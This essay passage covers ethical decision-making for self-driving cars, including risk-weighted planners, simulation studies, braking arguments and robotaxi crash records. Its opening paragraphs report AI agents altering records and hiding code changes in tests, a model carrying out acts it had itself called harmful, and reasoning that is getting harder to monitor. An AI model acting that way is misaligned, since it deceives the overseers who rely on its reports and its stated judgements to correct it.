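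Even the newer methods have limits. Anthropic later reported that some agents in simulated workplaces still altered records or hid changes to computer code. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's admission is more credible because it comes from inside the company that published the successes. It is also compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training generalises much better than other training, but not that any of it generalises everywhere.

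In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model often described an act as harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried it out during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed the original incident partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The model could evidently make the right judgement without acting on it.

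People also fail to do what they think is right, so this gap doesn't prove that a machine lacks moral judgement. But it weakens any argument that infers a model's conduct from its answers. The advice experiment shows that training on answers can change actions a great deal, but developers learned this only by measuring the actions.

A model's explanation of its choice won't always reveal the gap either. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Researchers can look for warning signs in a network's internal activity, but those methods are still developing. A carmaker that used a language model to plan a route through an emergency would therefore need to test where the car went, even if the model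 had answered every trolley case well.

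## Tests of ethical driving software in simulation

Simulated traffic lets developers see where a car goes in an emergency without endangering anyone. The Ethical Decision Head made only one decision per scenario, but other research groups have built ethical principles into software that drives a simulated car continuously. Their programs mostly divide small risks among the people nearby, on every stretch of road, and rarely choose a victim.

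### How a planner compares paths

A common type of planner generates many candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores them, follows the best one for a moment and then starts again. To take safety into account, it estimates each person's risk on each path:

risk = probability of a collision × harm if the collision happens

Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury. Suppose path A gives the car a 2 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the collision would do the pedestrian harm of 0.5. The pedestrian's risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. The same collision would do the car's passenger harm of only 0.05, so the passenger's risk is 0.001. Path B stays further from the pedestrian but closer to oncoming traffic:

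| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.010 | 0.005 | |
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.007 | |
| Total risk | 0.011 | 0.012 | A |
| Highest risk to anyone | 0.010 | 0.007 | B |
| Difference between the two | 0.009 | 0.002 | B |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A. One that protects the worst-off person takes path B, and so does one that tries to treat people equally.

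Developers can combine these aims by giving each one a weight. If the score is *w* times the total risk plus (1 − *w*) times the highest risk, path A scores 0.010 + 0.001*w* and path B scores 0.007 + 0.005*w*. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is B if *w* is below 0.75 and A if it is above.

A weight can also apply to one person's risk. If the pedestrian's risk counts 1.2 times as much as the passenger's, both paths have a total of 0.013, and with any higher weight path B is better on total risk too. Another weight sets how much risk counts against progress, because the car could usually make everyone safer by slowing down.

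The software makes these choices without anyone having written down a verdict on a trolley case. In any one encounter, the car will probably hit no one on either path, but the same software makes the same choice every time. Over a million such encounters, path A would cause total harm of 10,000 to pedestrians and 1,000 to passengers, while path B would cause 5,000 to pedestrians and 7,000 to passengers. The weights therefore affect who gets hurt, even if the car never faces an unavoidable collision.

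### Five principles in one planner

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner of this type based on five principles. A trained neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives the probabilities of collision. The rest of the planner uses written formulas.

The harm formula comes from records of crashes in the United States. It depends largely on how suddenly a collision changes someone's speed, which is

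other party's mass / combined mass × speed at which the two collide

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 95 percent of the collision speed and the car's by about 5 percent. The formula also uses the angle and the part of the vehicle hit, and it treats people inside vehicles differently from pedestrians and cyclists. By design, it excludes age and gender, so it would treat the 30-year-old and the 80-year-old in the earlier example alike, even though the older person is more likely to die.

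Four of the principles affect a path's score:

- Least total risk: the average of everyone's risk should be low.
- Equal treatment: the differences between people's risks should be small.
- Protection of the worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be low, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility: the risk of someone who helped to create the danger counts for less.

The planner multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, with responsibility as a deduction from the first. It never deducts all of anyone's risk, so the risk to even a reckless driver always counts toward the total. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't judge responsibility well. A car can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running from an attacker.

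The fifth principle is a cap on acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path above the cap if a path below it exists. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and minimises only the risk score. The planner needs no separate crash mode, because an unavoidable collision is a case in which every path is bad.

Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows the effect of the cap on a country road, where the car is behind a slow scooter and trucks are coming the other way. Without a cap, the benefit of going faster outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. With a cap of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. When it planned one second ahead instead of two, it could not properly assess the risk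 of overtaking.

### Who got hurt in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems from several countries. They weighted its ethical principles equally and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one that did not consider risk. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

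The dissertation repeats the test with different weights and also tries three principles separately. It adds up the harm from every simulated collision:

| Planner | Harm to the car's side | Harm to other road users | Pedestrians' and cyclists' share of that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Three principles combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
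| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equal treatment only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Protection of the worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner did 46 percent less harm than the standard one, because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. Using the three principles instead of the selfish approach reduced total harm by only another 2 percent.

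The distribution of harm changed much more. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 56 percent, while harm to the self-driving car's side rose by 6 percent. Subtracting harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the total for other road users shows that harm to the rest, mainly people in other vehicles, rose from 3.16 to 4.23. This supports the objection to relying on machine learning, because the choice of target made little difference to the amount of harm but a large difference to who suffered it.

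The separate tests also show that an attractive principle can work badly in a planner. Equal treatment did the least harm to pedestrians and cyclists but raised total harm by about a third compared with the combined planner. A planner can make risks more equal by raising its own risk, which helps nobody. Protecting the worst-off did almost as much harm as ignoring risk, probably because this version of the principle ignores probability and so treats a remote chance of a severe crash as worse than a likely moderate crash. That result doesn't count against Leben's maximin proposal, which compares people's chances of survival.

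Two or three severe crashes could account for the whole difference between 3.41 and 1.50, because one collision can add as much as 1 point of harm for each person. In the earlier test with equal weights, the simulated collisions under the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to other road users as a whole, despite the clear difference in estimated risk.

The scenarios aren't typical of real traffic, either. Their designers made many of them deliberately dangerous, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition solved only 36 to 50 percent of the problems they faced. Other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a vehicle behind may drive slowly into it without braking. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore couldn't test the responsibility principle, since only the self-driving car could avoid a collision.

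In most scenarios, an observer would hardly notice which planner was driving. But in some, different principles favoured positions for the car two seconds later that were more than 10 metres apart. Geisslinger says the ethical choice matters most in these scenarios. Developers could search for them automatically and ask people about them, instead of inventing dilemmas that may never affect the car's behaviour.

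### Where the weights came from

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted society to settle the weights. For the dissertation, Geisslinger estimated them with an online survey that corrected a weakness of the Moral Machine, in which every outcome was certain. In each of nine questions, participants chose the better of two options that gave two people different probabilities of a collision and different amounts of harm. Each answer narrowed down the weights that could explain a participant's choices.

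The average weights of the 247 participants included in the results were 53.5 percent for minimising total risk, 34.7 percent for protecting the worst-off and 11.7 percent for equal treatment. With some set of weights, the formula explained all nine answers for 80.6 percent of participants, compared with about 7 percent for random answers. But participants disagreed widely about the weights, which the averages don't show. Most participants were men, and many were in their twenties and from Germany.

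Survey respondents gave more than a third of the weight to the principle that caused the most harm when the planner used it alone. They could not have learned this from the survey, which showed them single choices and not the results of applying a principle thousands of times. People who set weights need to see both. They would still have to make a moral choice, because a planner that only minimized total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the combined planner but slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists.

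According to a later study of driving software, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the original planner took some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The two-path example shows such a conflict, and the weights resolve it. But a weighted sum changes the principles it combines. Someone who believes that the worst-off should always come first doesn't believe that a large enough saving in total risk can outweigh the claim of the worst-off.

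*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) mentions a related complaint, that it is unclear how the designers of such planners selected the principles and resolved conflicts. The finished formula is easier to inspect than a neural network because anyone can read its weights, but reading them doesn't show why they are right.

### Learning to drive within a risk limit

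Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same risk formulas to train a driving agent called EthicAR, which learns from reward instead of scoring a list of candidate paths. At each step, a neural network chooses a speed, a position across the road and how long to take to reach them. Ordinary control software then plans a smooth path and follows it.

EthicAR keeps its driving reward separate from its ethical cost. The reward favours progress, a suitable speed and smooth driving, and penalises collisions. The cost combines total risk, equal treatment and protection of the worst-off, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a limit. Training works on the quantity

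expected reward − λ × (expected cost − limit)

where λ increases while the cost is above the limit and decreases while it is below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 1.0. Fast driving earns 100 points of reward at a cost of 1.2, and careful driving earns 90 at a cost of 0.9. When λ is 0, fast driving wins by 100 to 90. When λ has risen to 50, fast driving scores 90 and careful driving scores 95, so the agent learns to drive carefully.

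Dangerous moments are too rare for an agent to learn much from them in ordinary training. EthicAR therefore stores its experiences and more often replays those whose reward or cost it predicted badly. If 999 routine moments each had a prediction error of 0.01 and one dangerous moment had an error of 5, choosing in proportion to error would replay the dangerous moment about a third of the time instead of once in a thousand. The training program partly compensates for the extra replays by giving frequently replayed experiences less weight each time.

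Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios from traffic that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest of three cost limits, the average risks were:

| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, counting only the car's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
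| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical, without the extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |

The ethical version, EthicAR, reduced the risk to others by 82 percent compared with the standard version. In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a narrow road with queuing traffic in the opposite lane. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. Both had the same penalty for hitting a cyclist, so the difference came from the cost.

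The advantage over the selfish version is less certain. The gap in risk to others was 0.028, but each version's results varied by about 0.07 either way across the tests. Li and Okhrin emphasise that considering other people also made the car safer. That was true under the two stricter limits, but under the loosest one the selfish version's risk to itself was lower, at 0.025 against 0.031.

Basl and Behrends warn that training on crashes could make ordinary driving worse. The extra replay of dangerous moments did not obviously do so in this test, since all the versions ended up with similar driving rewards in training. This is only mildly reassuring, because the replayed events were risky situations in recorded traffic, most of which were presumably avoidable and none of which required a judgement about whom to hit.

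The agent learned how to drive, but Li and Okhrin chose its priorities. They gave the three principles equal weight, chose the cost limits, and set the driving penalties: 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The reward formula thus penalizes driving off an empty road as much as hitting a pedestrian, which few people would defend, and only the separate ethical cost distinguishes the two.

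The agent also had an easier task than a real car. Li and Okhrin assumed that it had accurate information about everything around it. During training, they estimated the risks to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths those people actually took, with some random error added. A real car has to predict those paths, and someone about to step into the road is often hard to predict.

### What other road users can see

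Both projects estimate everyone's risk from the self-driving car's point of view. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses an important difference between the information available to the car and to other drivers. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

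Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore makes two risk estimates for each pair of road users. The car's risk depends on its uncertainty about the other person's movements, and the other person's risk depends on their uncertainty about the car's. The researchers compared a planner that counted only the car's risk, one that counted only other people's, and one that counted both equally. They ran 683 scenarios involving junctions, merging and motorway driving, and varied how well other road users could predict the car.

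The planner that counted risk to both the car and other road users increased the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent, compared with the planner that counted only the car's risk. Counting only other people's risk worked worst, even judged by total risk, because it put the car in considerable danger without making others consistently much safer.

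Considering other people's knowledge didn't always make the car more cautious. It accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could predict it well, and slowed down to merge into a larger gap behind both when they couldn't, much as a considerate human driver would.

However, these percentages describe estimated risk, not collisions, and Tolksdorf and colleagues judged the planner by the same estimates it was minimising. They also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what drivers expect from a self-driving car are still at an early stage. Most importantly, the simulated drivers could not react to the car, although the best reason to avoid surprising people is that they might brake suddenly or swerve.

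### Braking in a straight line

Developers would have less need for elaborate weights in emergencies if braking were always best when a collision is unavoidable. Davnall's argument that it is relies on tyre grip, which a car has to share between slowing down and turning. In the earlier example, someone steps out 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car used all its grip to turn, it would move only about 75 centimetres sideways before reaching them. It would probably still hit them, and at a much higher speed than if it had braked.

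Davnall adds that a car that exceeds the grip of its tyres starts to skid and may spin. Cars protect their occupants best in a frontal crash. In one analysis that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph (48 km/h) was 3 percent in a frontal impact and 25 percent when another object struck the driver's side. A car that brakes in a straight line is also easier for pedestrians to avoid.

The argument also applies to cases with different numbers of people on each side. A car's sensors may not detect someone standing behind someone else, so the car can't always count a crowd. People may also move. If children run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, the children may jump back into its path.

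The physics is less decisive at high speed. With the same brakes, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop. If five people are 30 metres ahead, braking reduces the impact speed to about 61 km/h. Swerving instead could move the car up to 4.7 metres sideways, but it would hit anyone there at nearly 100 km/h. Tyre grip alone doesn't determine whether hitting one person at that speed is worse than hitting five at 61 km/h. Davnall's case against swerving then depends on the risk of losing control and the uncertainty of the car's information, both of which better sensors and control software could reduce.

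Davnall limits the firm conclusion to crashes involving a single vehicle. If a truck is heading towards the car, mounting a low kerb before braking may be safer. Hard braking can also be wrong when a truck is following too closely and the object ahead is only a loose tarpaulin. Davnall admits that such cases have no easy answers, but still thinks braking is a reasonable general policy for them.

Braking in a straight line also fits existing road law. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a Stanford researcher's similar view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles, and that this essentially solves the trolley problem. Road law is a good guide to whether a car may drive onto the pavement, but it is less helpful for deciding how far a car passing between a truck and a cyclist should stay from each. An emergency stop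 doesn't settle that question, which Geisslinger's planner handles continuously.

### How current self-driving cars plan

Commercial systems rely much more on learning than Geisslinger's planner does. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's main model as three connected networks. One quickly locates nearby objects by combining camera, radar and lidar data. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets the whole scene, including details such as a police officer's hand signals. The third uses the output of both to choose what the car does. Waymo trains the networks together on real driving, adjusting their connections to better predict what the driver did.

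Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their systems as single networks that handle the whole driving task. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company had abandoned its older, more modular software partly because "codifying human values was really difficult". Teslarati quotes him more fully as saying that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and can learn human values from human driving. One example is whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane.

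This is the argument from machine learning, made by someone who builds the cars. It is convincing for puddles, because drivers deal with them every day and mostly choose sensibly. It is much less convincing for unavoidable collisions, because recordings contain few of them and drivers with no time to think make mistakes, as Sütfeld and colleagues found in a simulator.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system in the car that checks every path the main learned model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to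 self-driving*, 2026).

A check of this kind combines bottom-up and top-down design, and it works well when at least one path is safe. If every path leads to a collision, rejecting unsafe paths leaves none, so the software must rank them or use a fallback such as an emergency stop. Waymo's article doesn't explain what happens then. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner explicitly minimises the risk score in this case.

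The part of the system that reasons in language probably wouldn't decide either. Waymo says vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. At 50 km/h, a car covers its 12-metre stopping distance in less than a second. Faster networks would be steering, so even if the language model would answer a trolley case wisely, its moral judgement could matter only through those networks' training or through cautious driving beforehand.

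Waymo trains for rare dangers, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a motorway. Its description of this training doesn't mention cases where someone will be hurt whatever the car does, and Elluswamy's puddle example isn't one either. Both companies' public descriptions are too general to show how their cars would divide an unavoidable risk. Outsiders can read the weights in Geisslinger's planner, but they can learn a commercial car's priorities only by testing it or studying its crashes.

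### From simulated traffic to real roads

Waymo's simulator is much more elaborate than the academic ones. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes the company on its billions of miles of virtual driving and on its World Model, a generative model that produces realistic driving scenes. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. In its own simulator, other road users respond when the car brakes or swerves.

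This removes the main weakness of the CommonRoad tests but introduces another source of error, because a program now determines how people behave when frightened. It may have plenty of data on drivers who give way at junctions but very little on pedestrians who see a car swerving towards them. If simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, the car may learn that swerving towards them is safe.

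Waymo also uses an AI Critic to find bad driving, so that the driving software doesn't evaluate itself. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all run on the same foundation model. This makes them easier to improve together. It also means they could share a blind spot, so that the simulator fails to produce a certain danger and the Critic fails to notice it.

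Academic planners have the opposite problem, because anyone can inspect their formulas but they have had little testing on real roads. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich reported that it had validated Geisslinger and colleagues' algorithm only in simulations and planned to try it on a research vehicle called EDGAR. Road tests could show whether the car estimates risks accurately in ordinary traffic, but not safely repeat the collisions that the comparison between the planners depends on.

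No simulator can show how often a real car will need its emergency priorities, because the simulator's builders choose how many emergencies to include. The 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios might contain as many dangerous moments as a real car meets in years of driving, or far more. A developer therefore can't tell from a difference of 1.91 in harm to pedestrians and cyclists how many people a better set of weights would save in a year.

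## Crash records and the number of lives at stake

Whether settling dilemmas in advance saves lives depends on four quantities:

1. how often a car faces both an unavoidable collision and a real choice about whom to hit
2. how often a settled answer would change what the car does
3. how many deaths that change would prevent
4. how many deaths the work would cause, by delaying self-driving cars or making them worse at ordinary driving

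Researchers now have good measurements of how often robotaxis crash. Estimates of how often they face a dilemma are still mostly guesses.

### How often a car has a real choice

Even a perfect self-driving car would sometimes crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes one waiting at a red light, hemmed in by other vehicles, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because a collision will follow whatever the car does. Some of these states would still occur without human drivers. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall notes that US crashes in 2000 included 256,000 with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists.

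The car at the red light has little choice, so it isn't in a trolley case, but Goodall's other examples do include a choice. In one, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time, but otherwise leads to a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on. In another, from *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel. The car can hit the child, or it can hit the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. Goodall adds that a real car might swerve as far as it could without touching the wall, which could avoid hitting the child if the child kept moving.

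Keeling cites examples like these against people who say that cars will never face a trolley case. The examples show that a car could face one, but not how often.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* credits Samuel Schwartz with the argument that even very rare trolley cases add up over a large enough distance. People drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so if a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. The 12 trillion miles is an estimate of actual driving, but the rate of one case per 12 billion miles is a supposition used to illustrate the argument.

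Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures about self-driving cars, made a lower guess in *Let the policymakers handle the "trolley" problems* (2016). He suspected that a real choice of victim comes up about once in 100 billion miles, or 30 times a year in the United States. This is about an eighth of Schwartz's figure per mile, but both guesses work out to about one case for every 1,200 road deaths. Schwartz's 1,000 cases compare with about 1.2 million deaths on the world's roads each year, and Templeton puts US deaths at 12 per billion miles, or 1,200 per 100 billion. The two guesses don't confirm each other, but on either one, trolley cases are a tiny part of the harm that traffic does.

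The figure of 1,000 a year also depends on what counts as a trolley case. Freewheeling describes a father who ran over a rabbit on an icy road because braking might have caused a fatal skid, and counts this as a real trolley case. By that definition, trolley cases are common, but very few involve a choice between human lives. The figure can support the claim that many lives are at stake only if it is limited to those few, and the rabbit case is not evidence of how often they occur.

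The calculation also assumes that self-driving cars do all the world's driving. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. At one trolley case per 12 billion miles, a fleet driving that much would meet one about every 58 years.

Self-driving cars may also face dilemmas at a different rate from human drivers. In *Yikes* (2016), Templeton expects them to face fewer. The cars have two separate braking systems and can test their brakes each time they use them, so the Moral Machine's brake failure should almost never happen. They also know where the crossings are and can slow down before blind corners. Himmelreich doubts that a car would have enough control to choose a victim, which also suggests a low rate. But Templeton accepts that software may have a choice when a human driver would have had no time to make one. Reports of human crashes would not include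 those cases.

Experience on the road won't settle the matter soon. Freewheeling quotes a Google engineer, Andrew Chatham, who said the company's cars had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother. That is to be expected from a small fleet, even if Schwartz's figure were ten times too low. To show with 95 percent confidence that such cases are rarer than one in 12 billion miles, a fleet would have to drive about 36 billion miles without one. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 173 years.

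Templeton suggested the quicker method of searching detailed reports of fatal crashes for drivers who could not avoid a collision but could choose what to hit. By 2016, he had not read of any such case. Researchers could also replay the crashes in simulation with a self-driving car to find choices that the human drivers missed. Waymo has done something similar with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it took the place of the driver who had to respond. The other 18 percent would be a good place to look for crashes in which the car could choose what to hit.

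### Whether an answer would change what the car does

A settled answer to the trolley problem is useful only if the car can recognise the situation and act on it. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas and colleagues call arguments about such dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use and say they should not inform engineering or policy. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, summarises the practical objections that trolley cases are unlikely on real roads, difficult to detect, and too hard to respond to reliably.

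Detection is difficult partly because the car's sensors may not supply the facts it needs. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* points out that cars can't reliably tell children from adults or detect whether another vehicle is carrying passengers. The rarity of real dilemmas makes the problem much worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a real dilemma arises once in 12 billion miles, and the car saves four lives by swerving into one person instead of hitting five. Suppose also that once in a billion miles the software mistakes something harmless for a crowd, and the car swerves and kills a pedestrian who was in no danger. Over 12 billion miles, the car would save four people and kill 12 by mistake. It would have to make this mistake less than once in 3 billion miles to save more people than it killed this way.

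This is a strong argument against a separate crash mode that takes over when the car detects a dilemma, rightly or wrongly. It applies less to a planner like Geisslinger's, which has no such mode. That planner can still misread a scene, but it compares the probabilities on every path, so an uncertain detection of a crowd would count for less than a clear detection of a pedestrian.

Even when the car identifies the situation correctly, the best action may be the one it would have taken anyway, such as the emergency stop that Davnall recommends. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants regulators to make braking the default instead of evasive action. He adds the philosophical reason that nobody has found a widely accepted solution to the trolley problem. One response is to rule out diversion, as Thomson eventually did.

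If cars should nearly always just brake, settling the harder ethical questions would rarely change what they do. But Goodall says that at motorway speeds, swerving while braking, or even swerving and accelerating, is often more effective. The answers may therefore matter in a very small share of dilemmas on city streets and a larger share on fast roads. Nobody seems to have measured either share, but developers could do so by varying the risk weights in simulated crashes and counting how often the car's action changes.

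Choosing between damage to an empty vehicle and harm to a person is easy, and the answer could change how the vehicle behaves. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* reports the delivery company Nuro's claim that a vehicle with nobody on board can put people's safety ahead of its own contents. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half the miles Waymo's robotaxis drive in California also carry no passenger. On those miles, there is no passenger to weigh against a pedestrian, and hardly anyone would object if the car hit a wall to spare someone.

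De Freitas and others have since proposed an alternative to dilemmas. *Inside Autonomous Vehicles* describes their goal as driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These qualities are more useful for judging everyday driving than an answer to the footbridge dilemma. But someone still has to set priorities, such as how much discomfort or delay is reasonable to protect a cyclist.

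### What robotaxi records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and reductions:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
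| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95 percent |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82 percent |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes that other people caused. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, which Waymo adjusts to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32 percent that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

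Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but independent researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction varied from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

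Neither comparison covers the whole industry. IIHS also identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but nobody can calculate crash rates for those companies because they did not publish how far their cars had driven without a human driver.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of Waymo's miles were empty and that an empty car could never be in an injury crash. All of the injury crashes would then have happened on the other half of the miles, at a rate 64 percent below the human one. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82 percent too.

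Waymo's figures compare its cars with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, mostly on city streets without snow. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being safer than a human driver is not enough to make a car acceptable. One of their concerns is that total risk could fall while some people's risk rises. Goodall gives the example of cars that reduce deaths overall but kill more cyclists. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, since injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80 percent. However, some transfers of risk, such as from large vehicles to small ones, would not appear in these figures.

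The records provide much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately from serious injuries, because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. By Goodall's figures, US vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles in 2009. At that rate, average drivers would have been in only about four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99 percent confidence that its cars have a lower rate than average drivers.

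The records also don't show whether a car had a choice before it crashed, but they do suggest an upper limit on how often that happens. Even if all three or so of Waymo's most serious crashes had involved a real choice, the rate would be one in about 90 million miles. Schwartz's figure of one in 12 billion is more than 100 times lower, and the crash totals don't show where the true rate lies between the two. Most of the remaining crashes are probably poor candidates for a real choice. Nearly half of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and IIHS found that Waymo's cars had reduced the rate at which they rear-ended other vehicles much more than the rate at which other vehicles rear-ended them. A car hit from behind is usually in the position of Goodall's car at the red light.

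### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, published in 2017 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, modelled the effect of waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. As Waymo describes it, the model compared deploying cars that crash only slightly less often than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Deploying earlier prevented more harm under several sets of assumptions.

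Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and that self-driving cars would kill 900 a year if they replaced those drivers now, or 100 a year if they replaced them in ten years. If the early cars also improved until they killed only 100 a year, deploying them now would save at least 1,000 people over the ten years. But if their crashes caused a backlash that kept the much safer cars off the road for two years, 1,800 more people would die. The case for early deployment therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve and the public continuing to tolerate them.

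Events have not closely matched either choice in the model. Waymo's cars are already much safer than average drivers by its own measure and IIHS's, but there are few of them. The total distance they have driven since the service began is less than a hundredth of one percent of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. When its cars were driving 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Most of the harm from delay now comes from the slow spread of safe cars rather than from waiting for the first one.

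Waiting for an answer to dilemmas would be even harder to justify than the waiting RAND studied. The developers in RAND's scenarios would use the time to make every mile safer, whereas an answer about dilemmas would improve the outcome of only a few crashes. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) calls this a "meta-trolley problem". Society is like the bystander at the switch, debating whether to pull it while human drivers kill about a million people a year.

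Templeton, who used the same phrase in 2016, adds that many proposed answers would require abilities that cars don't otherwise need. A car can avoid hitting people without knowing whether there are two or three of them, whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet, or what lies beyond the pavement. Building and testing these abilities would take time.

However, this harm arises only if cars have to wait for the work to finish. Templeton himself recommends dealing with trolley cases in a later version, after the cars are on the road. Developers could then change the risk weights in a software update. The argument from delay is a strong reason not to require a complete answer before deployment, but it doesn't justify giving up the search for one.

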